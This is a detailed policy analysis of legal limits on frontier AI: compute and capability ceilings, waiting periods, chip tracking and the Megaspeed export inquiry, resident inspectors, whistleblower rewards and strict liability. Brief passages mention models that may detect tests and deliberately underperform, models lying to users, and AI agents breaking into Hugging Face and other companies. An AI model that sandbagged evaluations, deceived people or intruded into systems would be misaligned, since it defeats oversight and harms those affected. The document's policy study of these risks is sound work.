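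### Too weak, too risky or self-serving?

Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a loss of control. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, which he acknowledges is a generous estimate of the delay because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. With r at 1.5, the six waits would delay progress by only 28 days.

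Häggström also objects that Anthropic would adopt the longer wait only if its competitors did too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever the others do. Amodei would reply that stopping leaves the field to less careful developers, and that a company can get others to follow its example. He says rivals have often copied Anthropic's safety practices after losing job candidates over them. That might make a 14-day wait worth more than the few days lost to it, but a practice that slows a company's research is harder to copy than one that helps it recruit.

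Other critics worry about losing the lead to China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A 126-day delay that applied only to them would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reply while Chinese developers depend on following American ones, but it gets weaker as they catch up.

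Some critics also suspect that Anthropic's proposals mainly serve Anthropic. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that an earlier appeal from the company for global coordination was not "a genuine call to slow down", and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. In October Hashim warned that the company's leaked draft bill could prevent stronger regulation. Postponing a training run and moving senior researchers off capabilities work are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, since both could set Anthropic back in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

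## Legal ceilings on training compute and capability

A legal ceiling sets a level of training compute or capability that no developer may exceed, whereas a waiting period only slows improvement. Most laws that mention training compute use it only as a threshold for determining who has legal duties. Under California's SB 53, a developer that uses more than 10^26 operations must publish and report certain information, but may still train a model ten times as large. The Hawley–Blumenthal disclosure bill of 2025 uses the same figure, according to CongressDocket. A ceiling at that figure would make the larger training run illegal, however carefully the developer tested the model.

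Setting a ceiling too low does more harm than setting a threshold too low, because it keeps useful models from being built rather than just creating needless paperwork. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023, called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. By November that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had turned the idea into a draft moratorium that drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

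### A treaty limit of 10^24 operations

The most detailed proposal comes from researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to keep anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. Barnett, who helped write the draft, uses it in *The Closing Window* as the model of what governments might one day want to impose. Its limits are as follows:

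| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Over 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, over 10^23 operations | Forbidden |

The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's threshold, and developers had already exceeded it by the time of the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but the limit on further training would prevent large improvements to them. The draft cites arms treaties that also set limits below existing levels, such as the 1922 naval treaty that made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

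Developers could get around a limit on compute by finding better methods, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered computers, and better ways to design and make AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid. Funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work would also be illegal. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars and medicine.

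The closest American precedent for a ban on publishing AI research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Whether the Act is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Such a ban would raise the problem of prior restraint even more directly than requiring a licence to release a model, because a research paper is plainly speech.

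### What one country could do alone

A national legislature could enact the same ceiling and research bans for companies within its reach, but it couldn't inspect data centres in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't make anyone else stop, the next developer might need a couple of years. Six months is a modest gain for such a drastic law, but more than the 126 days that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day waiting period.

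The physicist Anthony Aguirre has a plan that starts with one country. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two caps:

- No more than 10^27 operations may go into any AI output. This total includes preparing data, and if a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, it also includes the larger model's training.
- No AI system may run at more than 10^20 operations a second, which is roughly the output of 100,000 H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip when Aguirre wrote.

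The American government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request would go to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. The government would then press other countries to follow, warning that it might lift the pause if they refused. Runs above 10^25 operations would have to be registered within about a year.

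The cap on running speed applies to in-house use, which a limit on training does not cover. Under the cap, a company could not link unlimited copies of its best model into one research team. But it might divide them into several teams and call each a separate system, so the law would need a good definition of a system.

Aguirre's cap allows a thousand times as much training compute as the MIRI ceiling. It would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, while the MIRI ceiling would almost certainly have stopped all of them.

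### How quickly a fixed ceiling loosens

A ceiling on training compute doesn't limit effective compute, which also depends on algorithmic efficiency. If the ceiling is C and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years

effective compute at the ceiling = C × g^t

If g is 6, the effective compute of models trained at a fixed ceiling grows 100-fold in about 2.6 years, since 6^2.6 is roughly 100. To keep effective compute constant, the ceiling has to fall sixfold every year. The table shows how these results vary across the range of estimates of g that Barnett collects.

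| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run at a fixed ceiling is worth 100 times as much | Where a ceiling of 10^24 would have to be after two years to keep effective compute level |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 |

A ceiling that falls sixfold a year from 10^24 FLOP reaches 10^22 after 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can do that much training in about a week. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is the largest their treaty would leave unmonitored. The problem gets worse as chips get faster, because an unmonitored cluster of the same size can do more training each year.

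Legislators could write a yearly reduction into the law, but they would have to guess the rate. If the ceiling fell threefold a year while efficiency rose sixfold, then after three years a training run at the ceiling would match one that used eight times the original ceiling at the original efficiency. Efficiency also improves in jumps. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless both America and China accepted it.

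A fixed ceiling would still slow progress. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute rises 100-fold in about 1.4 years. With training compute frozen, the same increase takes 2.6 years. The difference would be smaller if compute has been growing more slowly than outsiders thought, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests.

### Would a ceiling slow efficiency research too?

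These figures assume that efficiency would keep rising at its old pace under a ceiling. It might rise more slowly, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, some of which have to be large. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. People in the industry also report that many ideas work in small tests and then fail in large ones, so researchers who weren't allowed to run large tests wouldn't learn which ideas are worth keeping.

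But there is also good evidence that a ceiling would leave many innovations unrestricted. In 2025 Barnett looked at the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher, about half of them took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 operations, which is a thousandth of the MIRI ceiling and small enough to need no approval. A ceiling also limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. A company could use 10^26 operations to do 100,000 experiments of that size, and a ban on giant runs would free up the chips for them.

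As a rough estimate, a 100-fold gain would take a little over seven years instead of 2.6 at the rate Patel and Han measured for public methods and data in small training runs. Leading companies also have unpublished methods, which this rate doesn't cover.

AI systems that do research have weakened the case for relying on a ceiling alone. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, METR guessed that AI assistance explained most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. If a ceiling became law now, companies could use today's models to get more out of each permitted training run. Barnett argues that once such models exist, governments have to control how people use them as well as what they train, which is much harder.

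Scher acknowledges that it is not publicly known how far computing power limits frontier research. A legislature that wanted to be sure of stopping efficiency gains would therefore have to restrict the research itself. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored two bills that would stop part of AI development, though neither defines its limit by a number of computing operations. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, including those already under construction. It covers any site used to develop or run AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI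 chips need.

Companies would keep their existing computing and could move some of it from serving customers to research. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical accounts, cutting off every customer would produce a one-time increase of only about 30% in capabilities work. After that, growth in computing would nearly stop, at least in the United States. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder to build the same data centres abroad.

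The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the gains from AI with workers, and protecting communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. A deadlock over union jobs or electricity prices could therefore keep a limit on frontier AI in place for years.

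Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. A company that broke the ban would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told reporters "a more measured approach" was needed.

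### Ceilings on capability

The Sanders–Casar ban limits what a model can do rather than the compute used to train it. This is attractive because capability is what makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms can't weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

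A legal ceiling on capability needs a defined limit. The sponsors' summary of 3 September defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call and Cappelletti describe the bill unveiled later that month as covering AI that exceeds human abilities. The difference could determine whether a model already on sale is illegal. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the summary, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals humans at most mental work.

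The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, the clause on deception might cover most chatbots, because researchers have documented current models lying to their users. The new AI department would have to decide how much deception triggers the ban.

Officials could test a model against a capability ceiling, but ordinary tests become less informative as scores approach the maximum. If human experts score 95% on an exam, a slightly better model and a vastly better one may both score close to 100%. To tell them apart, testers need problems that the experts can't solve and a way to check the answers. That is feasible in mathematics and programming but much harder for skills such as persuasion or military planning.

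Test results may also understate a model's capabilities. Developers would want low scores, as they would under a limit on growth, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. A low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless if the model is good at deceiving people.

The greatest difficulty is that a breach is discovered only after the model exists. The Sanders–Casar department would "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence, but nobody could prove that every copy was gone, a problem Barnett raises. A cautious company facing dissolution might stop well short of the limit, so a vague ban could slow it more than legislators intended. A reckless company might continue, hoping that prosecutors could never prove what its model could do.

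The MIRI draft avoids some of this by combining both kinds of ceiling. It forbids superintelligence, then presumes that anyone who trains beyond the compute limits without permission is trying to build it. An inspector would only have to show how much compute the developer used.

### Lost benefits, overhang and rival countries

Any effective ceiling would block some useful AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses to industry and investors and the end of America's technological lead. Existing models and specialized tools would soften the loss, and Aguirre thinks specialized tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Opponents can reply that this is hard to know in advance, and that a new general-purpose model may turn out to be good at medical research it wasn't designed for. The MIRI draft is based on the view that even a 10% chance of human extinction would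 be unacceptable. People who think the danger is far smaller, or that a few years of caution would be enough, have little reason to accept a halt that could last decades.

Critics also worry that a ceiling would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that leads to a sudden jump in capability when the cap is lifted. If a country froze the size of training runs for three years while its supply of chips grew fourfold a year, the largest possible run would be 64 times the size of the largest legal one, and developers could use all of that computing power as soon as the cap ended. Methods that help only at large scale would add to the jump, but most efficiency gains would not, because developers would already have used them in smaller models.

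Such a jump could be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced, because nobody would have experience with the models in between. Governments could reduce the risk by raising the ceiling in stages. Three fourfold increases, six months apart, would use up the 64-fold overhang while leaving time to study each new generation. Governments could also stop chips from accumulating, as the data-centre bill would in the United States. A ban on large training runs might partly prevent this accumulation anyway, because companies would have less reason to buy chips.

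The same stock of chips would help a country break a treaty. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because it would also end the use of today's models, and because they think inspectors could catch a violation in time.

Rivalry with China is the strongest objection to a ceiling in one country. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was far ahead. Casar said some people in the tech industry opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Industry leaders may be more open to a shared limit. The findings in Sanders's data-centre bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in 2026 that they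 would favour pausing or slowing down if other countries did too.

Under Aguirre's conditional pause, the US would stop first and resume if other countries refused to join. The option to resume limits how far the US could fall behind, but China could catch up during the months of negotiation, and ending the pause would not restore the US lead.

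## How unauthorized training would be found and stopped

No American law forbids a large training run, so officials have never had to catch an illegal one. To enforce a permit, a waiting period or a ceiling, they would need to know where advanced chips are and how large data centres use them, or learn of a violation from an insider. They would then need the power to stop the work and punish those responsible. Most of the relevant experience so far comes from export controls, which the United States has used since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips.

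### Knowing where the chips are

A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips from the factory far more easily than they could trace chips already sold.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to export chips, ask exporters for sales records and, if the host country cooperates, inspect a foreign buyer's premises. It can also change its licensing policy without Congress, as it did in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). Ordinary sales between American companies need no licence, so these powers do not give the government a register of chips in the United States.

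Licensing depends heavily on what sellers and buyers tell officials. In March 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to pause all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026) quotes their complaint that the department's export-control bureau could not rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome".

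Location checks would give officials evidence that doesn't come from the seller. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require them on advanced chips for export. Barnett would go further and require every new AI chip to pass a location check in order to work. Officials would still have to trace the millions of chips already in use through sales records and inspections.

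### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known test of chip tracking. American investigators suspect it helped send restricted Nvidia chips to China. A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

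No public finding establishes that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Prosecutors had not announced charges by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

There are also allegations about how officials handled the case. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel wrote to the investigators in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its investigation. The headline of *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions both events, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The Times reported that the Justice Department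 had asked for the case, which would also explain the pause.

*Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Congressional Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts affected the investigation into suspected diversion of chips to China. *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after the Times' coverage, but his resignation is not evidence of where the chips went.

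Even if every allegation about interference is false, the case has moved slowly. Commerce opened it in 2024 but waited until May 2025 to ask Nvidia for records. Another 17 months passed between the inspection and the joint statement, long enough for a developer to finish four 120-day training runs. Megaspeed was still not on the department's trade blacklist on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Singapore's government, which had asked for American help in September 2025, complained that it got "limited information or assistance".

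Commerce seems to have spotted Megaspeed early. Its investigation began in 2024, before Times reporters first heard talk of the company in August 2025 and before Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote in October to request one. If the official account is right, the government was much better at noticing a suspicious buyer than at establishing what had happened. Enforcing a law against unauthorized training would require quicker answers. Prosecutors can still win a smuggling case after the chips have arrived, but regulators can't reliably destroy a model once it has been trained.

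### Who is renting the chips?

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not where the person using it is. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that for nearly twenty years the American government did not treat selling cloud computing as an export. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model, but it left office without finishing the rule. California's SB 1047 would have required similar checks on customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill.

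The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, and two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version. It still needs Senate approval and the president's signature.

On 19 November 2026, without waiting for the bill, the Trump administration put into force a rule that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

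"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the training speed assumed in the MIRI treaty draft, a customer with that many chips could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. Reaching 10^26 would take about four years. The rule therefore covers customers with much less computing power than frontier training has usually required.

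Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several features that make it hard for a provider to ignore:

- Data centres that share work as one system count together.
- The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips.
- Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence for services they already supply.
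- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, except in qualifying transactions with American-owned companies.

In practice, cloud providers will have to find out who owns their customers. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider can't safely avoid asking. But the rule doesn't require providers to check what a customer is training, and an American company can rent any number of chips. Congress could extend the ownership checks to domestic customers and use them to enforce a training permit.

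It is too early to know how well the rule works, and its legal basis may be challenged. Morrison Foerster calls some of its statements about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules.

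### What is running in the data centre?

Officials who know the chips' owner and customer still don't know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large computing clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced the reporting requirement. Under the state disclosure laws, officials learn about a company's safety practices, but inspectors have no right to see its training runs.

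Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to catching unauthorized training, because it would put government evaluators inside the leading companies. FRONTIER's private auditors would also see a company's internal models, but they would report only about every six months, so a 120-day training run could start and finish between reports.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978, and both Barnett and Scher suggest copying the arrangement for AI. An inspector who sees engineers every day is more likely to notice an unexplained project than one who visits twice a year. Outsiders from METR learned a lot during eleven weeks inside Anthropic, though Anthropic had invited them and controlled how much they could publish.

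Monitoring the chips directly would depend less on what staff chose to show an inspector. Software or hardware could record enough about a data centre's work to distinguish training from ordinary use, ideally without revealing customers' data or the company's methods. Barnett judges that these mechanisms have not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that they would have to withstand attacks by governments before rival countries trusted them. If the mechanisms failed, countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but everyone would lose the use of existing models.

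Scher also suggests testing models for unexplained improvements. If a company's new model is far better than its approved computing power should allow, officials have a reason to investigate. They wouldn't have proof, because nobody can predict capability from computing power precisely enough.

### Hearing about it from the staff

A large training run needs engineers, and some of them may object to breaking the law. Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects.

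California's SB 53 protects employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend federal protection to people who report AI security failures or legal violations. These measures make reporting less risky for employees but don't pay them to report.

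The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in successful cases. Scher notes that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill from 2025, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rewards for reporting illegal training would depend on the size of the fines. At the same percentages, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would earn an informant at most $300,000, which may be little to an engineer whose shares are worth millions. If a company defied a FRONTIER order for 30 days and paid the maximum fine, the reward would be between $30 million and $90 million.

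Insiders are especially valuable because they can report violations that monitoring misses. If inspections found half of all violations and employees independently reported half, together they would uncover three-quarters. The gain would be smaller if companies gave sensitive work only to their most loyal staff.

Regulators could also require companies to have several employees from different divisions certify that no forbidden research is under way, much as American chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Scher calls this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Certification would at least make it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody had known.

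### Stopping the work and punishing those responsible

Once officials find a violation, how quickly they can respond depends on whether they must go to court first. The table compares laws in force with bills that failed or are still proposals.

| Law or bill | Who can order a halt | Does the order cover training? | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control law (in force) | Commerce Department, by letter | Only where it involves an export | 20 years in prison |
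| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | No | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | No, only sales in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Yes | 30% of the cost of training compute |
| FRONTIER (July 2026 text) | Commerce Secretary | Yes | $10 million a day and ten years in prison |
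| Sanders–Casar ban (2026) | The ban applies without an order | Yes | Dissolution of the company and 20 years in prison |

The fastest existing power took effect within a day in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after a letter from the Commerce Department. But Anthropic was a well-known company with a product on public sale, and officials can't order a halt to a project they haven't found.

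Daily fines put pressure on a company that is already under an order, but they may not deter the first violation. A company can expect to gain from an illegal run whenever the run is worth more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the run is worth $2 billion and the chance is one in two, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion, which is 400 days at FRONTIER's maximum rate. A company caught after a month would owe $300 million at that rate.

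The threat of prison can deter executives when fines don't, because a company can pay an executive's fine but can't serve the sentence. It also gives engineers a reason to refuse illegal instructions. But prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused knew what they were doing, and such cases take time. The joint statement on Megaspeed reports charges, but not convictions, against 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

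Inconsistent policy can complicate those trials. In a Houston smuggling case, a judge ordered prosecutors to produce White House communications about Trump's deals to let vetted Chinese customers buy advanced chips. The judge withdrew the order in June 2026 and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). If presidents enforced a training law against some companies and waived it for others, defence lawyers could make similar arguments.

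### Policing research is harder than policing hardware

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve, which is why the MIRI draft would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's June 2026 paper, lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying such a ban, from interviews to automated reviews of computer code. The paper doesn't settle which research a government should forbid.

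For known companies, Scher thinks automated checks are the most promising. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and alert a human inspector only when something looked like forbidden research. Another could monitor what people ask existing models to do. Officials could also check the code for every large training run for undeclared methods. This would keep the results of secret research out of the biggest data centres, even if officials never found the researchers. Most of these tools need a lot of development first, and someone has to make sure the reviewing AI is reliable.

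Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Researchers can develop many innovations on a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. At present, officials can at least look for the researchers. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of them matter to frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Barnett adds that it would be hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

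That advantage disappears if AI can do the research, because a secret project would then need only computing power. Scher therefore considers limiting how good models may become at AI research. One option is to allow no more than 5% of the training data to be computer code and to require a low score on tests of AI research. Companies would lose much of what they now sell to programmers, and no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

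### Why waiting makes enforcement harder

Barnett expects each of these tasks to become harder as more chips reach more countries and better methods let developers do more with each chip. Recent work suggests that training spread over many sites is becoming more practical, which would weaken rules that rely on watching a few large data centres.

A government could undo some of these changes, for example by repairing a monitoring system or starting to punish violations it used to ignore. Barnett rates the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, and better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Public dependence on AI and the political influence of AI companies may also make later governments less willing to act.

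Enforcement may stop being feasible without warning, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips now and encourage small users to rent computing instead of buying it, even if they don't yet want to restrain AI. Sceptics can reply that the same uncertainty could justify almost any precaution. That objection is weaker against a chip register, which costs little and can be abolished, than against a permanent system for monitoring researchers.

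### Surveillance, trade secrets and state power

Recording who owns large numbers of chips intrudes on few people, but enforcing a research ban could involve monitoring software on employees' computers, regular interviews and secure offices where staff can't bring their phones. Scher also lists lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and regards whistleblowing as one of the least dangerous options.

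Chip controls carry risks. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building remote kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. A chip that stops working when it can't prove its location has something close to a kill switch, so a flaw in the system could shut down hospitals' computers as well as an illegal training run.

Inspectors could also leak trade secrets. A valuable training method may be a short idea that someone can remember and repeat, so confidentiality agreements offer limited protection. A leak would hurt the company and could speed up its competitors, defeating the purpose of a law meant to slow AI. Automated reviews that report only violations would mean fewer people see the code, but a hacker who broke into the review system could reach the secrets of every company it covered.

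As with licences and permits, officials could use their powers against a company they disliked. They could also use information from inspections for other purposes. Requiring a judge's approval for searches would help, though it would cause some delay. The allegations in the Megaspeed affair concern the opposite danger, that a rich company might persuade officials to leave it or its customers alone. Judicial approval would not prevent this, because judges never see the cases that officials decline to bring. Independent inspectors and regular reports to Congress on unresolved cases might help prevent it.

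## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Permits, waiting periods and ceilings all need officials who can spot a violation, while liability law relies on victims to bring claims. A developer may train and release whatever it likes but has to pay if its model hurts someone. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and sometimes the best way to do that is to delay training or release.

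Liability appeals to some people who dislike regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. It also cites legal experts who doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent goes rogue, or how careful its developer has to be.

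### Negligence and strict liability

In most accident cases, the victim has to show that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the company's activity caused the harm.

A developer might adopt every safeguard that a court would consider reasonable and still leave a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. It would not be liable for that catastrophe under negligence law, but it would be under strict liability, which gives it a reason to invent better safeguards, limit who can use the model, or not build it at all. Negligence law does little to encourage that last option, because a jury can fault a company for skipping a particular test but will seldom find it careless for training a large model.

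American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. These activities are uncommon and can put other people at great risk even when done carefully. Frontier AI may fit that description, since only a handful of companies train the models and none can make one fully resistant to misuse. A judge might disagree because more than a billion people use AI, so advocates of strict liability want legislatures to settle the matter.

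### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed the best-known plan for using liability against AI catastrophes. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists the plan's three parts: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

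Strict liability alone is too weak because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If the developer has $100 billion in assets, it expects to pay at most $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to the public but only $500 million to the company, which would refuse to buy it for $2 billion.

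Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's actual losses. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would use them to make companies pay in advance for catastrophes that they could never pay for afterwards. Suppose the same developer also has a 10% yearly chance of a $100 million accident with the same underlying cause. The developer's expected payments fall $9 billion short of the expected harm, so a court would have to add $90 billion to the award for the smaller accident, since a 10% chance of paying $90 billion is an expected payment of $9 billion.

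Several incidents in 2026 were the kind Weil has in mind. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing. An ordinary damages award to Hugging Face might cover the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. Under Weil's plan, the court would also consider how likely the same failure of control was to cause something far worse.

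Compulsory insurance, by contrast, makes the developer pay before anything goes wrong. If the law required $500 billion of cover and the insurer judged the risk correctly, the premium would be at least $5 billion a year. The developer could still lose its own $100 billion, because the harm would exceed the cover.

| Rule | What the developer expects to pay each year | Share of the expected harm |
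|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $1 billion | 10% |
| With $500 billion of compulsory insurance | $6 billion | 60% |
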